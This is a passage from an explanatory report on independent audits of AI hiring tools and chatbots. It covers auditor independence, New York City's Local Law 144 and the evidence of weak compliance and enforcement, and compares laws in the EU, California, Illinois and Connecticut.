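Pooled payment, random assignment and re-audits have the best evidence, and they were affordable in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the total cost at about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cutting pollution, and the benefits at about $7,300. AI audits would cost more, and fewer people can do them. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for several years when it needs a long time to learn a client's business. The insurer's auditor might serve for three years, with a different firm regrading part of its work each year.

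Accreditation can exclude firms that lack the skills, but it doesn't change who pays the auditors. In Gujarat, most of the accredited firms that the researchers measured still under-reported pollution. Brundage and colleagues would add an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit body that could withdraw a firm's accreditation. They base the idea on the US board that has overseen the auditors of public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Such a body would need to repeat some audits itself to know whose accreditation to withdraw.

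Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and probably worth requiring, but it can't do much on its own. In a 2002 article summarised by Management And Accounting Web, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued that investors can't accurately adjust for a conflict of interest that an auditor discloses. Disclosure may even make auditors more biased, perhaps because they feel they have given fair warning. The researchers also doubted that penalties would help, since people can't choose to stop a bias they don't notice. Disclosing the scope and terms of an audit is more useful than disclosing only the auditor's tie to the company, because it shows readers what the company could have influenced.

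Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and standard contract terms that would stop companies from choosing auditors likely to favour them. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. A period of a year or two would weaken the temptation to please a future employer. But many of the people who understand these systems best have worked for the companies that build them, so a long ban could leave auditors less competent. A lighter rule would temporarily bar new recruits from auditing their former employers.

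Unlike auditors, liability insurers lose money by believing a flattering audit if they have to pay when the résumé model discriminates. An insurer can charge more for a system that nobody has examined properly, or choose the auditor itself. But it has no financial reason to care about harm that never produces a claim, and rejected applicants seldom learn enough to sue. An insurer competing for customers might also accept a superficial audit. And it has nothing to lose if its policy excludes AI risks. Insurers have asked governments to allow such exclusions, according to Brundage and colleagues, who want governments to settle the requests quickly.

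The same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much an audit depends on the company's word.

- Level 1 is the peak of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for developers of the most capable AI systems.
- Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company as a whole. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
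- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect the conclusions.

These levels would make vague claims such as "independently audited" more informative by showing, for example, whether the auditor had accepted the company's assurance that its logs were complete. But they measure only how thoroughly an auditor checked the company. An auditor with extensive access who wanted to keep the client could still interpret every doubtful case in the company's favour, so the levels need to be used alongside the paper's rules on independence. The paper also calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company.

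Companies could adopt some of these remedies without waiting for a law. Suppose ten insurers with chatbots each pay £50,000 a year into a fund. An administrator that no insurer controls randomly assigns an auditor to each chatbot, pays each auditor £40,000, and uses the remaining £100,000 to regrade a fifth of their work and cover its own costs. The auditors publish their results in a common format, and no insurer can dismiss an auditor or withhold a report. The weakness is that joining is voluntary, so, as in Gujarat, the companies with the least to hide would have the most reason to join. An insurer with a bad chatbot could stay out and hire its own auditor.

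## What happened where the law required outside audits?

A company with a bad system can stay out of a voluntary audit scheme. New York City was the first place to make outside audits of commercial hiring software compulsory. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Most employers that researchers have examined since then have published no audit, and outsiders can't tell how many of them were breaking the law.

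### What Local Law 144 requires

The city council passed the law in November 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, finished the detailed rules in 2023. The main requirements in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* and those rules are:

| | Requirement |
|---|---|
| What the auditor measures | Selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two |
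| Who can be the auditor | Anyone capable of impartial judgement who has had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool, and has no job with the employer or vendor and no financial interest in either |
| Whose data | Records of real applicants, from one employer or several; test data only if real records are too few |
| What the employer publishes | The audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose group is unknown |
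| How often | At least once a year |
| Penalty | Up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, with every day of use counting separately |

Employers must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that they will use such a tool. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but Local Law 144 doesn't oblige the employer to offer one.

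The law applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the rules, software does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The résumé model in the running example meets this test because recruiters simply interview the highest-scoring applicants. If the employer gave equal weight to the score, a recruiter's reading of the résumé and a short phone call, the same model would fall outside the law.

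Under the rules' definition of independence, an auditor cannot own shares in the vendor, but the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor. In one of the rules' examples, the employer asks the vendor for an audit and the vendor gives the auditor the data. Gujarat's factories had much the same arrangement before the experiment there.

The law also sets no pass mark. In another example from the rules, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Twelve of 16 Hispanic men score above the median, but only three of 12 Asian women do, which gives the women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with those results could publish them and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, although it might still violate other discrimination laws. Publicity is supposed to push employers towards fairer tools and let applicants avoid the worst ones.

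The required audits cover race and sex, but not age or disability. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research that attributes these omissions partly to industry lobbying. The law has no rules about false answers to customers, so it doesn't apply to the insurer's chatbot.

### How a good result can hide bias

For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Few employers interview half of their applicants, so this comparison can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. In the earlier example, women's scores averaged a fifth of a standard deviation below men's. If men and women applied in equal numbers, the published ratio would be about 0.85, but if the employer interviewed only 10% of the men, the ratio of interview rates would be 0.69.

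Missing data can also change the result. In one sample audit in the rules, the tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, which gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84. The calculation leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and the White selection rate stayed the same, the ratio would fall below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data affects real audits too, and that many tools could be violating the four-fifths rule once it is taken into account.

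Auditors may also leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, though they must explain why and publish the group's numbers. In the same example, an auditor could exclude the 41 Native American applicants. Excluding small groups avoids publishing very unreliable ratios, but it leaves them with the least protection.

The rules also let auditors combine data from several employers, which can conceal bias in particular jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* examined a vendor whose overall figures passed the four-fifths rule and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of individual positions. Those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports that the study covered 4 million applications for 1,700 positions. Roughly 40,000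 more applications would have gone forward if the vendor's software had advanced Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most-favoured group.

A vendor could update its model the day after an audit, and the employer could still rely on that audit for up to a year. The audit also covered only one tool, whereas hiring has several stages. *Applied and Filtered* found that men and women can do equally well overall while large gaps remain for particular stages, sectors or salaries.

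### How many audits employers published

In September 2023, two months after New York City began enforcing its AI audit law, Fleischer-Black could find published audit results from only five companies, even with tips from lawyers and auditors (*NYC AI Audit Law*).

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes a more systematic search about three months later, in which 155 students acted as job seekers and looked through the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). The audits they found looked good. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of the study, 13 distinct reports contained 386 impact ratios, 96% of them above 0.8. About a fifth of the ratios had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups.

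Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, because one report can cover several tools or jobs. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit, while an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. Some of that software only stores applications, so the gap doesn't show how many companies broke the law.

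The six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding the reports and extracting the data. The city keeps no public collection of audits, and employers post them on careers pages, in privacy policies or elsewhere on their websites. Some employers and auditors replaced the first year's audit with the second year's at the same web address, which erased the only public evidence of whether the tool had changed. One report disappeared before the researchers could save a proper copy. An ordinary applicant would have little chance of comparing employers, though the law was supposed to make that possible.

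Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits, a standard machine-readable format, and a requirement to preserve old audits. These changes would be cheap and would help other auditors check the results, but they would not produce audits from employers who never commissioned one.

### Why so few audits appeared

The low numbers could mean that employers were breaking the law, that the law covered few of them, or that they had stopped using the tools. *Null Compliance* found audits posted by 18 of the 391 employers, but the researchers couldn't tell how many of the other 373 should have posted one. If half of the 391 used a covered tool, about 9% of those had posted an audit; if only 20 did, 90% had. *Applied and Filtered* reports the result as 5% of *covered* employers, which *Null Compliance* did not establish.

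There is at least some evidence or a plausible motive for each explanation.

- **Narrow scope.** Employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered, and nobody outside can see how much weight recruiters give to a score. Two employers can use identical models and have different legal duties.
- **Evasion.** An audit that shows a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue or attract the attention of federal regulators. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine under Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year and notes that discrimination cases can cost much more. An employer might reasonably conclude that publishing a bad audit was riskier than publishing none.
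- **Abandoned tools.** Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers chose not to use such tools at all because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it.

Other possible explanations are more innocent. Some employers may not have heard of the law, may have been waiting for an auditor while the auditing industry was still new, or may have posted a report where the students didn't look.

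The law's narrow scope probably explains much of why employers don't publish audits, since it gives them a legal and hard-to-detect way to avoid doing so, but the published evidence can't show how much. The city could find out by choosing employers at random and asking what software they use, how recruiters use the scores, and whether they have commissioned an audit they did not publish. The answers would differ depending on whether an employer had dropped its tools, classified them as outside the law, or ignored the law.

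The same uncertainty makes the good results hard to interpret. An employer that gets a ratio of 0.6 can fix the tool, stop using it, reduce its weight in decisions or not publish the audit. The law would succeed if the employer fixed or dropped the tool and fail if it hid the audit, but in any of these cases the bad ratio would be missing from the published results. The 96% figure is therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

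The law also places its duties on employers, but most of them rent their software from vendors. An employer and its auditor usually can't see the vendor's training data or how its model works. Auditors interviewed for research cited by Gerchick and colleagues had trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the law was loose enough for employers to select favourable data.

### What the state's auditors found

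In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, says these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells such audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same figures.

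The 17 were only potential violations, and one company could account for several. They are still striking because all 32 companies had already made some effort to comply. The department took the companies from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so its review excluded companies that had published nothing.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. A working helpline would still have received few complaints, because applicants usually learn that an employer uses such a tool from the notice the law requires, and an employer that ignores the law doesn't give that notice.

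The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it cited limited resources. The first defence is weak because neither its complaints system nor its review of published audits was likely to produce such evidence. *Null Compliance* had concluded that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that the department could do so and rarely did. The department had also made little use of its investigation manual or of the city's technology office, which had agreed to provide technical help.

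The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, of which the department accepted ten in full and one in part. The accepted changes included better handling of complaints, more technical help and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. The department declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. These refusals matter more than the changes it accepted, because employers who publish nothing are the hardest to catch through complaints.

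### Enforcement in 2026

The department has since become more aggressive in general. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning that the law firm WilmerHale sent to clients in November, says that the new commissioner, Sam Levine, has brought the approach he used as head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. The mayor has given the department more money and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division. Its priorities include pricing, subscriptions and algorithmic decisions, and WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools and customer-service chatbots.

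These resources could make random inspections practical, but the rules on hiring tools have stayed much the same. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which covers July 2026 to June 2027, proposes changes to the consumer protection chapter's rules on hidden fees, tax preparers and funeral prices, but none to its rules on hiring tools. The council has also passed the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. The study could help answer the question that the low publication figures leave open if the researchers can see unpublished records.

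The department has also proposed rules on AI chatbots, according to WilmerHale. Those could matter more to the insurer than Local Law 144 does.

### Laws elsewhere

Other laws divide the work differently among developers, users and outsiders.

| Law | Does it require an outside audit? | Does it cover bias? | Does it cover hallucination? | How often must someone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, for covered hiring tools | Yes, by race and sex | No | Every year |
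| EU, Digital Services Act | Yes, for the largest platforms and search engines | As one of several risks | Only where false content creates a wider risk | Every year |
| EU, AI Act | Not for most hiring systems | Yes, for high-risk systems | Partly, through accuracy rules for high-risk systems | Throughout the system's life |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Depends on the standards | Depends on the standards | No compulsory schedule |
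| Illinois, HB 3773 | No | Yes, in employment | No | No set schedule |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | No | Yes, through discrimination law | No | No set schedule |

**European Union.** Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (2022) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the act, which include assessing risks such as discrimination. The fee can't depend on the result, and no auditor may serve the same company for more than ten years in a row. Companies must publish the reports, and the first appeared in late 2024. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to say what it will change or explain why it won't.

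The act also gives outsiders a legal way to obtain a company's data, which Local Law 144 does not. Article 40 allows approved researchers to request internal data to study these risks, and detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. But the act would not help anyone examine the employer's résumé model or the insurer's chatbot, since neither is a platform of that size.

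The EU's AI Act (2024) does cover the résumé model, because it treats most hiring systems as high-risk. Under Article 72, the developer of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. Article 26 requires the employer to monitor the system too and keep its logs for at least six months. This is closer to continuous monitoring than anything in Local Law 144, but the companies do the monitoring themselves. Most hiring systems don't need an outside assessor's approval before sale either.

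These duties were due to apply to hiring systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. A chatbot that only answers customers' questions is generally not high-risk, so the act mainly requires the insurer to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system. It doesn't require anyone to measure how often the chatbot is wrong.

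In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about people who assess AI systems. One of them, SB 813, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary framework run by the state's Government Operations Agency (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The law provides for "independent verification organizations", which must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. Working groups will help identify the safety standards.

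The second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The registry could help the insurer find a qualified auditor but would not require the insurer to hire one. It also would not be a public collection of audits, which New York lacks.

The two laws could eventually lead to useful checks for bias or hallucination, but they emphasise safety risks, and much depends on which standards the state adopts. CIO Dive says the verification organisations can assess whether systems comply with state law, which would seem to include California's laws against discrimination. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a new commission to write minimum and advanced standards, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. The version Newsom signed gives that work to an existing agency.

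Illinois and Connecticut regulate the effects of hiring software without requiring audits. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on legally protected groups. The law also bans using postal codes as a stand-in for group membership. Employers must tell employees when they use AI for employment decisions, but in June 2026 the state postponed the detailed rules on how to do so.

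Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, will require employers to tell applicants and employees what the tool is for, what personal data it analyses and where the data comes from. The law applies when the tool's output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, which appears to be a wider test than New York's. It might cover a tool even if the output is weighted equally with two other criteria.

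Laws like those in Illinois and Connecticut don't require audits, but they still give employers reason to test for bias. In Illinois, an employer that never examines its résumé model risks a discrimination claim it could have prevented. In Connecticut, courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge such a claim, so a careful audit could help an employer defend itself. By contrast, an employer that publishes an unfavourable audit under Local Law 144 may be giving evidence to people who want to sue it.

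Lawsuits can also reach vendors, which have no duties under Local Law 144. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its products. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. According to Dunham, the judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal discrimination law because it screens applicants for its clients. A court can order a company to hand over records that no auditor could obtain by asking. But litigation is slow, and it starts only when someone suspects discrimination and can afford to sue.
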